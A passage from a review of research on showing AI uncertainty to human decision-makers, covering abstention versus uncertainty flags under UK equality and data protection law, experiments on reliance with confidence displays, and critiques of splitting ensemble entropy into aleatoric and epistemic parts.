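Sargeant and colleagues cite this study as a caution about abstention, but it applies equally to flags. A confident mistake has low entropy, so the official sees it without a warning under either design. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, having them decline uncertain cases improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to.

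### The argument under the Equality Act

Direct discrimination, one of the two main kinds in UK law, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, it cannot be justified. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, though they regard the question as open. Courts have generally required a very close match between the criterion and the characteristic, as with pregnancy and sex. Entropy also depends on the quality of the data and the fit of the model. In the example of groups A and B, the flag matches group membership exactly, but the entropies of real groups would usually overlap.

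Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, it arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In a 2017 judgment published by The National Archives, the UK Supreme Court described banning it as one way to "level the playing field". An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

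Applied to abstention, the argument is that the entropy threshold covers everyone but puts some groups at a disadvantage, because it sends their members more often into a slower and less consistent process. The lender's legitimate aim would be to reduce wrong refusals. To show that abstention is proportionate, the lender would need evidence that officials make fewer such mistakes without the prediction, and that no less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues list three alternatives: recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and using flags. Separate thresholds might raise the question of direct discrimination again, since they use group membership openly.

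If the disadvantage comes from poor calibration within a group, the case against the lender is stronger, because the lender could have corrected the fault.

A flag is easier to defend because every applicant goes through the same process, and the official keeps the prediction and receives extra information about it. A disadvantage arises only if officials misread the flag. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider flags legally preferable, but not always lawful. If flags led to biased refusals at a bank, it would have to consider fuller explanations, better training or a requirement to record reasons for each override.

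Public bodies, unlike private lenders, are also bound by the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and nobody had to prove that it was. By the same reasoning, a public body that buys a reoffending tool should ask the supplier whether the probabilities are calibrated within each group, and should keep checking once the tool is in use.

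Data protection law gives organisations another reason to prefer flags, which is that flags could help them avoid legal safeguards. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that new UK rules took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the rules allow most fully automated decisions, provided that people can obtain information, make representations, contest the result and have a human intervene. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender could cite the flag as evidence of that involvement even if its staff approved every prediction by habit. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the entropy, whether it triggered a flag, and the official's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

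### Evidence on human overrides

The legal preference for flags does not settle whether officials make better decisions with them. Sargeant and colleagues say that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. But their source, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examines bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial.

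Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have, and nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

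These results favor showing judges the prediction, since withholding it leaves the whole decision to them. They also raise a concern about flags, which may encourage more overrides by judges who override badly. But the study covered overrides of all kinds, and judges might do better on cases where the algorithm is uncertain.

Evidence about actual lenders is more mixed. *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined US mortgage applications, most of which lenders assess with underwriting software. In about 14% of cases the software gave no firm answer. Among these, minority applicants with white loan officers were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be approved than comparable white applicants. In the other cases, the gap was about one percentage point. Part of this difference is to be expected, because lenders approved over 90% of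 the other applications but only about 70% of the unclear ones, so the unclear ones had more room for a gap.

When the loan officer also belonged to a minority, the gap in unclear cases was 1.2 points smaller. In separate data on government-insured loans, minority borrowers defaulted less often if a minority officer had handled their application. Frame and colleagues infer that these officers had better information about the applicants, so their judgment did add something.

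The remaining gaps may not all be due to prejudice. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* that minority applicants were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants with similar recorded risks. They think even this gap overstates discrimination, because lenders also consider risks missing from the data.

Withholding a prediction can also remove useful encouragement to be lenient. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the risk levels, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cutoff. This may be because judges who follow a recommendation share the blame if the decision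 turns out badly. However, an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), reported that the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a similar outcome, in which officials set aside favourable advice more often for one group.

### Withholding and flagging in experiments

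*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) came close to comparing the two designs directly. Bondi, Koster and colleagues showed 198 people photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred to humans because its score fell in an unreliable range. The accompanying message had four versions, each used for 20 photographs.

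| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | about 59% |
| The prediction only | about 56% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the prediction as well, as a flag does, cancelled most of the benefit.

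The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to do poorly on the same photographs. Where the model was wrong, people were close to guessing and easy to sway. Seeing only the prediction, compared with no message, raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong.

Whether showing an uncertain prediction helps depends on how often such predictions are right. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was right exactly half of the time. If people kept reacting in the same way, showing the prediction would help once the model was right more than 63% of the time. In the full set of deferred photographs it was right 57.7% of the time, so showing the prediction would still have done slight harm. In the lending example, a calibrated model is right for about 70% of group B, so showing the prediction could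 help there. These comparisons are rough because the two reactions were measured without the deferral notice. Bondi and colleagues also do not expect their results to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

An AI's abstention can itself affect doctors' decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI assessed three possible causes for each patient. For some causes, one group of clinicians saw predictions that were mostly wrong, while another saw a message that the model was deferring to them. For these causes, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without any AI, 50% with the predictions and 55% with the deferral message.

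Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more of the treatments that patients needed (42%, compared with 31% without any AI), while needless treatments stayed at about the same level. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A lender might likewise read a missing prediction as a bad sign.

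The experiment probably overstates the benefit of abstention. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. An entropy threshold cannot pick out wrong predictions that reliably, because with two labels, even a calibrated model's most uncertain predictions are right half the time. The experiment also had no group that saw the predictions with a warning.

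### How the safer design and the more accurate one can differ

Accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, but under discrimination law it matters who suffers them. Suppose a system is uncertain about 100 loan applicants, 70 of whom would repay. If it abstains and the lender sees no predictions, she refuses 20 of the 70 and lends to 10 of the 30 who would default, making 30 mistakes. If she sees the predictions flagged as uncertain, she refuses only 12 of the 70 but lends to 22 of the 30, making 34 mistakes. Abstention is more accurate, but the flag spares eight creditworthy people a refusal. If most of the 100 belong to one ethnic group, the flag is also easier to defend in court. The bank might still prefer abstention, because a default usually costs it more than a lost customer does. As in breast screening, the entropy threshold doesn't reflect which kind of mistake is worse.

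The legal preference could reverse if the numbers were different. Flags would no longer be the less discriminatory way to reduce wrong refusals if they led the lender to refuse more creditworthy applicants than abstention did.

To find out which of these happens in practice, researchers would have to randomly assign uncertain cases to abstention or flagging and count the wrong refusals in each group. Researchers have tested an entropy-triggered warning on people solving a shared puzzle, but none of the studies of lenders and judges above tested one. Wrong refusals would also be hard to count, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

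## Experiments that showed people the model's probabilities

A flag shows only that entropy has passed a threshold. A system can instead show the model's probability beside each prediction and let the person decide how much it matters. Researchers have tested such displays on tasks from pricing apartments to checking moles for cancer. Their results conflict, partly because some studies measured accuracy and others measured agreement with the model, which can increase without improving people's decisions.

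### Early results: more agreement, no clear gain in accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes from census records with an AI's help. When people saw the AI's confidence, they adjusted how much they relied on it, but their decisions were no more accurate. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, interpret this to mean that accuracy improves only if the person knows enough about the subject to complement the AI. If people are no better than the AI on its low-confidence cases, rejecting more of its predictions in those cases doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

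*Why not both?* (2025), a later experiment on a similar task, describes the same study more favourably, reporting that joint accuracy was higher with confidence scores than with explanations. Both accounts can be true, because confidence scores that help more than explanations may still help no more than predictions alone.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, measured in dollars how closely people agreed with a model. They asked 190 people (the first version of the paper, released in 2020, had 95) to estimate the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. One group saw only the predicted rent. Four other groups also saw a curve showing how probable each rent was: a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of $80, a wide one with a standard deviation of $250, a lopsided curve,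 or a curve with two peaks. The researchers drew the curves themselves so that all of them had the same mean for a given apartment.

On average, people who saw a curve ended up $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none. Those who saw the narrow bell curve ended up closest, but the differences among the five groups were only marginally significant. People moved towards the predicted rent even when they saw the two-peaked curve, which put almost no probability on it.

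People's revisions should have depended much more on the curve. Suppose a person's own estimates have a standard deviation of $200 and their errors are unrelated to the model's. The best average of the two estimates weights each by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, so the person should move 86% of the way to the model's prediction when the curve is the narrow bell, but only 39% when it is the wide one. The wide bell has 1.64 bits more entropy than the narrow one. People with a strong background in machine learning did revise their estimates most for the narrow bell, but there were only about ten of them in each group.

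The study could not show whether the estimates became more accurate, because the apartments were hypothetical. When McGrath and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy, they treated the model's own predictions as the true rents. They also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people forecasting hospital-bed use followed the model less when the display made the model's uncertainty easier to notice.

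People may have agreed with the model more because any figure makes a model look more trustworthy. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites a study in which people relied more on an AI when told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a two-way choice, no better than chance.

### Experiments that found better decisions

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy directly in two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read descriptions of real people and made a two-way choice about each one, such as whether a student would pass a class. The descriptions of people other than students came from census and credit records.

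In the first experiment, 445 people recruited online made 40 decisions each and learned after every decision whether they had been right. One group had no AI, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its probability. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy considerably. Seeing the probability as well raised it further, by about a quarter as much, judging from the test statistics, though this second gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy best when they saw the probability, and they took no longer to decide.

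In the second experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested four displays on 600 new participants. Each display showed either a single probability or a range, drawn as a needle on a scale or as a set of dots. They had expected ranges and dots to work better, but found no meaningful differences in accuracy. This suggests that the choice of display matters little, but it cannot confirm that showing uncertainty helps, because every participant saw some form of it.

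Marusich and colleagues obtained the gain in the first experiment with uncertainty values that they had calibrated using the true labels. They ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each record to get a range of probabilities, then used the true labels to choose between ways of producing the uncertainty values and to check the results. They write that without known answers the method would be "reckless and naive". A deployed system does not have the true label for a new case, so its developer can calibrate it only on past cases.

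The check also does not establish that predictions shown at 90% were right nine times out of ten. It used the Brier score, here the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and a score of about 0.25 separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones almost perfectly. With two labels, this is nearly true by definition, because the squared gap is below 0.25 whenever the true label has more than half of the probability, which is also when the prediction is right. The person sees 90% whether the prediction is right and scores 0.01 or is wrong and scores 0.81.

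It is also unclear how people used the probabilities, because Marusich and colleagues report accuracy but not how often people followed the AI. The gain could have come from better judgment, more agreement with the AI, or both. The AI was so much better than most participants that following it more often would have raised their accuracy. Of the 150 people who saw only its predictions, two did better than the AI, compared with seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty.

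The same ambiguity affects the experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, who came closest to showing people a whole label distribution. They asked 201 people to identify 32 photographs of plants and animals, choosing from six labels each time. Everyone answered first without help and then again with the labels ranked by an AI. Half also saw a probability for each label, with a coloured bar from green for probable labels to red for improbable ones.

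Without the AI, people were right 36% of the time. They reached 52% with the ranking and 57% with the ranking and probabilities. Someone who always chose the AI's first label would have scored 59%, so the probabilities may have helped mainly by persuading people to choose that label. Scores also varied less among people who saw probabilities, as they would if more of them were copying the AI. Showing the probabilities raised accuracy without significantly raising confidence, so people were slightly less overconfident.

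### Percentages and frequencies

Another explanation for the mixed results is that people find percentages hard to use. Cao and colleagues tested this with a task modelled on apps that check moles for skin cancer. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images, three of which showed cancer. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the model's raw percentage, one saw a calibrated percentage, and one saw the calibrated figure as a frequency.

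When people in the frequency group first gave a different answer from the AI's, they were more likely to switch to its answer if the AI was more confident. In the other groups, switching had no detectable relation to confidence. Calibration alone made no apparent difference, perhaps because it changed the displayed percentages by only eight points on average. The frequency group's result comes from 103 disagreements with the AI, involving about 13 people.

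The frequency display also changed the numbers people saw. A calibrated confidence of 72% means that about 72 of 100 similar images would be benign. The display instead applied the 72% twice, saying that the AI would call 72 of 100 images benign and be right about 51 of those 72. The same method would turn a confidence of 95% into 95 and then 90. The final numbers, 51 and 90, are much further apart than 72 and 95, so people may have responded to the exaggerated contrast rather than to the use of frequencies.

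None of the confidence formats stopped people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer, they switched to the AI's answer in 44% of cases without a confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, and the differences were not significant. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to these errors. For example, the AI called one of the cancers benign with a raw confidence of 94%.

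The most accurate confidence figure may not lead to the best decisions. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people decided more accurately when researchers deliberately overstated the AI's confidence. The researchers based the overstatement on a model of how people react to such figures.

### Following the AI too often, or at the wrong times

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice mixes two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases.

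Their framework considers the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the final decision follows the AI. Suppose there are 100 such cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 80% of the first 60 cases and on 30% of the other 40, and the available information is enough to tell the two groups apart. If the person earns one point for each right answer, the possible strategies have these average results:

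| Strategy | Times the person follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Follow the AI on the first 60 cases only | 60 | 76 |
| Follow the AI 80 times, on the best cases for it | 80 | 68 |
| Follow the AI 80 times, at random | 80 | 56 |
| Follow the AI 60 times, at random | 60 | 52 |

The best fixed strategy, always following the AI, gives the baseline of 60. Perfect use of the information gives the benchmark of 76. The difference, 16, is the most that a person could add by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues write R for the benchmark, B for the person's actual score, Rᵐ for the best score possible at the person's own reliance level, and Δ for the difference between benchmark and baseline. The two losses are

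reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

For someone who follows the AI 80 times at random, the reliance loss is (76 − 68)/16, or 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (68 − 56)/16, or 0.75. Discrimination is how well the person can tell when the AI's answer is the better one. Even if a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones very well, the discrimination loss can still be large if the person ignores the score.

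Correcting the reliance level alone can make decisions worse. If a warning persuades this person to follow the AI 60 times instead of 80, the reliance level becomes ideal, but the score falls from 56 to 52 because the person still chooses at random when to follow it. An experimenter who measured only the reliance level would count the warning as a success.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even a perfect decision-maker would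 have gained only marginally from also having the human answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing complementarity.

In the skin-cancer experiment, taking all four groups together, people were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The published counts imply that the AI disagreed with a person's first answer in 375 cases and was right in 289 of them. People switched in 154 of those 289 cases (53%) and in 46 of the 86 cases in which the AI was wrong (also 53%).

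These participants lost 135 correct answers by rejecting right advice and 46 by accepting wrong advice, although Cao and colleagues emphasise over-reliance. Final accuracy was 67%, up from 53% before people saw the AI's answers but still below the AI's own 80%. Part of the reluctance to accept the AI's advice was probably caution about cancer. People first called 59% of the images cancer, although they knew that most moles are harmless, and they were less willing to change an answer from cancer to benign than from benign to cancer. If they considered a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm, some of these refusals were reasonable, even though they would count as mistakes in a score that weights both errors equally.

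### When the person is unsure and the model is confident

To use a model's probability well, people also need some idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. *Why not both?* reports an experiment in which 112 people judged whether individuals in census records earned more than $100,000. The researchers chose the records so that the model was right 75% of the time, about as often as the participants. Each person saw equal numbers of records that were easy and hard for people, and equal numbers on which the model's confidence was high (above 80%) and low (below 65%).

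One group saw only the model's predictions, and a second also saw its probabilities. A third saw both, along with how many people in each income class the model identified correctly, and a fourth saw all of this with explanations. Of the four groups, only the three that saw probabilities were significantly more accurate than the model.

The two groups with the most information had already done better before they saw any advice, so the result does not show that the probabilities caused the difference. The predictions-only group improved most over its own starting accuracy.

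Accuracy improved most clearly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. This happened in three of the four groups, including the one that saw only the model's predictions, so seeing the model's confidence cannot explain that group's gain. A simpler explanation is that unsure people accept advice more readily and that a confident model is more often right. When the person was confident and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed in any group.

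The display did affect how people described their own behaviour. Those who saw only the prediction and its probability rated their reliance on the model 19% higher when it was confident than when it was not. In the other groups, the ratings barely varied with the model's confidence. Overall, people's self-confidence affected these ratings about three times as much as the model's confidence did.

This is a problem if people misjudge their own ability. In the skin-cancer experiment, 86% of participants correctly recognised a cancer that the AI had missed with 94% confidence, and their average confidence was 63%. On another image that the AI misjudged, 88% of participants were also wrong, with an average confidence of 67%. Participants could not have told from their own confidence which of the two images they were good at judging.

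Guidance on what people and AI systems are each good at might make uncertainty displays more useful. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) add such guidance in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* to address the displays' shortcomings. A person cannot tell from a probability of 60% alone whether to take over, but knowing that people tend to recognise this kind of image better than the AI does would help them decide.

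The amount of information may also matter. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both the moderate and high levels improved people's understanding of the AI, which was linked to more appropriate reliance. The high level did not make the AI seem more transparent, and the researchers recommend the moderate level.

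### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Own answer first? | Effect on following the AI | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Yes | Estimates $49 closer to the model | Not measured |
| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | No | Not reported | Small gain over predictions alone |
| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | 57%, against 52% with ranked labels alone |
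| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Switching depended on confidence only with frequencies | No fewer switches to wrong advice |
| *Why not both?* | Yes | Self-rated reliance varied with confidence only when the probability was the sole addition | Above the model's 75%, but no clear advantage over predictions alone |

The relative ability of people and AI probably explains much of the conflict. If the AI is far better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve accuracy, even if they ignore the differences between probabilities. This could account for the gains in the plant-and-animal experiment and in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues. When people and the AI are about equally good, accuracy improves only if people follow the AI in the right cases. They were about equally good in the census-income experiment, which found no clear benefit from the probabilities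 themselves.

What people and the AI each know also matters. Marusich and colleagues gave both the same facts, and they think this is why so few participants beat the AI. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or a doctor who has examined the patient, may be able to correct errors that participants in these experiments could not.

The experiments also differed in the feedback they gave. Participants in the experiments by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer after every decision, so over 40 cases they could work out how far to trust a given probability. Participants in the skin-cancer experiment got no feedback, and those in the census-income experiment got it only in 12 practice rounds. Repeated feedback can change how people read a confidence score, so a display that fails in a single short session might work for someone who uses it every day.

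Most of the experiments asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. This lets researchers see when people switch, but people may also defend an answer once they have given it. Marusich and colleagues showed the AI's prediction from the start. This is closer to how many real systems work, but researchers cannot tell what each person would have decided alone, which they need to know to calculate Guo and colleagues' two losses.

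Finally, some of the conflict may be due to chance. The skin-cancer experiment had about 13 people in a group, so it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Marusich and colleagues needed almost 450 people to detect. Their result was so close to the threshold of significance that it needs repeating, preferably with probabilities from a model calibrated only on past cases.

### Probabilities on display, but not entropy

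None of these experiments showed people an entropy value. In the tasks with two possible answers, entropy would have given no information beyond the displayed probability and would have been harder to interpret, since few people know whether 0.72 bits is high.

When there are more than two labels, entropy could add information to a display that shows only the highest probability. Suppose an AI that identifies species gives one label a probability of 50% for each of two photographs. For the first photograph, a single other label has the remaining 50%, and the entropy is 1 bit. For the second, five other labels have 10% each, and the entropy is 2.16 bits. The display would show 50% for both, but someone who can tell the two candidate species apart could settle the first case, whereas the second would require ruling out five alternatives.

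The coloured bars in the plant-and-animal experiment showed this difference because they covered all six labels. But no participants saw only the top probability, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the rest of the distribution helped. Testing this would require one group that sees only the top probability and another that also sees the entropy. The entropy could be presented as an effective number of labels, which is 2 for the first photograph and about 4.5 for the second. A shortlist of plausible labels would give much the same information without a number.

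## Telling people whether the data or the model is the source of uncertainty

Even a display of the whole label distribution does not show why the model is uncertain. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of responding to a drug. Perhaps half of all such patients respond, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from those who don't (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the training data may contain hardly any patients like this one (epistemic uncertainty). The entropy is 1 bit either way, but a doctor might act differently in each case.

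*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between data and model uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is doubtful.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

To tell the two types apart, developers often compare several models. An ensemble is a group of models for the same task, such as one network trained several times from different random starting values. The system averages the members' label distributions. If the M members give the distributions p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

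H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, which measures how undecided they are individually. The second is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which measures how much the members disagree and is zero when they all give the same distribution. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

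Researchers commonly read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. They reason that if we knew which model was right, only the variability in the outcome would remain.

| Members' distributions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

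Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5). The agreeing models are each completely undecided, while the disagreeing models are each fairly sure of opposite answers.

### What a person might do in each case

Someone who must decide immediately, with no other information, should act the same way whether the uncertainty comes from the data or the model, because the expected loss of each action depends only on the average probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source may be irrelevant to a forced decision. The source matters when the person can wait, find out more or draw on knowledge that the models lack.

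If one of the disagreeing models is right and the doctor can find out which, the chance of a wrong prediction falls from 50% to 10%. Choosing between the agreeing models doesn't reduce the risk. The doctor could accept it, pick a treatment that does little harm if it fails, or order another test. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new relevant variable can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but more examples with the same variables cannot. If the models disagree because they have seen few similar patients, a doctor who has treated many has a reason to prefer her own judgment.

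Clinicians seem to find the distinction between data and model uncertainty meaningful. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians on what a prescribing AI should show when it hands a case over to them. If the medical evidence favoured no single treatment, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted no recommendation. If the AI had seen too few similar cases, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation. About 60% said the two situations required fundamentally different approaches.

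Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and they were stating preferences, not treating patients. In the respiratory failure experiment described earlier, clinicians missed more necessary treatments when the AI withheld its predictions, so the display clinicians prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

### Two experiments with house prices

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people act on the distinction between data and model uncertainty in two online experiments, each with 80 participants. Earlier experiments had mostly shown a single uncertainty figure or only one type of uncertainty. Participants estimated US house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the area's median household income. They then saw simulated AI advice, given as a price range, and could revise their estimates.

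The display therefore showed a range of prices, not an entropy. Uncertainty in numerical predictions can be split in a similar way, using variance instead of entropy. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) splits the total variance into the average variance within the models and the variance between their mean predictions.

Holstein and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is what fraction of the way a person moved from their first estimate to the middle of the AI's range. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and ends at $350,000 has a weight of 0.5.

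In the first experiment, 40 people were told that the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty" and 40 that it was "knowledge uncertainty". All had to pass a comprehension check on the term. Each person judged 12 houses, and the range around the AI's estimate varied from ±3% to ±90%.

People relied less on the advice when the range was wider, and the decline looked steeper for knowledge uncertainty than for data uncertainty. At 90%, if the person's first estimate lay outside the range, the fitted statistical model implies a weight of 0.42 for knowledge uncertainty and 0.57 for data uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues treat the difference between the slopes as a finding in their conclusion, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

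The weight depended more on whether a person's first estimate already lay inside the range. If it did, the weight was roughly 0.3 however wide the range was. People may have taken the range as confirmation of their guess, even though a very wide range would include almost any guess.

In the second experiment, one group saw only the price range. The other group also saw a rating from "very low" to "very high" for each type of uncertainty. Each person judged 16 homes, which covered every combination of the two ratings. The average weight of advice was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, a difference that was not significant.

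Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight they gave the advice fell from 0.88 when both uncertainty ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The two types of uncertainty reduced reliance by about the same amount. The ratings may not have caused this decline, because higher ratings generally came with wider ranges. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often when aleatoric uncertainty was high. The corresponding result for epistemic uncertainty was not quite statistically significant.

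Neither experiment measured whether people's estimates became more accurate, but the simulated advice in the first gives some idea of how people should have reacted. The middle of the advised range missed the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, whichever label people saw. The label therefore carried no information about accuracy, so people had no reason to treat the two types of uncertainty differently.

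In the second experiment, the simulation added an error that grew with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty. People who wanted accurate estimates therefore had a reason to discount the advice more when the epistemic rating was high, but they did not detectably do so. With only 80 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

### Whether the two terms deserve their names

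Even if people learned to treat the two types of uncertainty differently, the display would have to identify them correctly, and several researchers doubt that the entropy split does. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the split but argue that mutual information measures conflict between models, not ignorance.

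Their main example is a large ensemble that has no information about a case with two possible labels, so its members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and 0.28 as epistemic. A display of these figures would show most of the uncertainty as coming from the data, although the ensemble has learned nothing about the case. If half of the members instead give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, the whole bit counts as epistemic, even though this ensemble has narrowed the possibilities to two.

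The aleatoric term has a related problem because it is the ensemble's estimate of how variable the outcome is, which can be too high or too low if the members are wrong. When Wimmer and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 images, the supposedly irreducible aleatoric term fell. When they reduced the images to three by three pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic term stayed very low for most of the models.

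*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) offers a partial fix by replacing mutual information with a sum of separate contributions from each label. Unlike mutual information, this sum always rises when the members' probabilities spread further apart around the same average. But it still does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects to the distinction between the two, arguing that researchers use these words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can refer to the variability of the training data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the average entropy of the current ensemble members. These can all have different values. How much uncertainty can be reduced also depends on which data the developer will collect and how the model learns from them. The entropy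 terms only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove or leave, and the estimates can be far off when data are scarce.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, can conflict with the usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. For example, a model might be trained only on adults, while a drug works for either 90% or 10% of children, depending on a biological fact that adult records do not reveal. If both possibilities are equally likely, the mutual information for a child is 0.53 bits, the same as for the disagreeing models above. No number of additional adult records would reduce it, but a few children's records would. A message that the model "needs more data" would not make clear that the developer needs different data.

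An ensemble may also fail to show this uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small networks on an abstract problem with the same probabilities. As training continued, the networks converged on the same hedged prediction, and the mutual information calculated from them fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005, while the true value remained 0.53 bits. Because the networks now agreed, a display based on them would have attributed the uncertainty to the data rather than the model. In another setting, where the data did not determine a unique solution, Young found that disagreement depended on the scale of the networks' random starting values.

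### The defenders' replies

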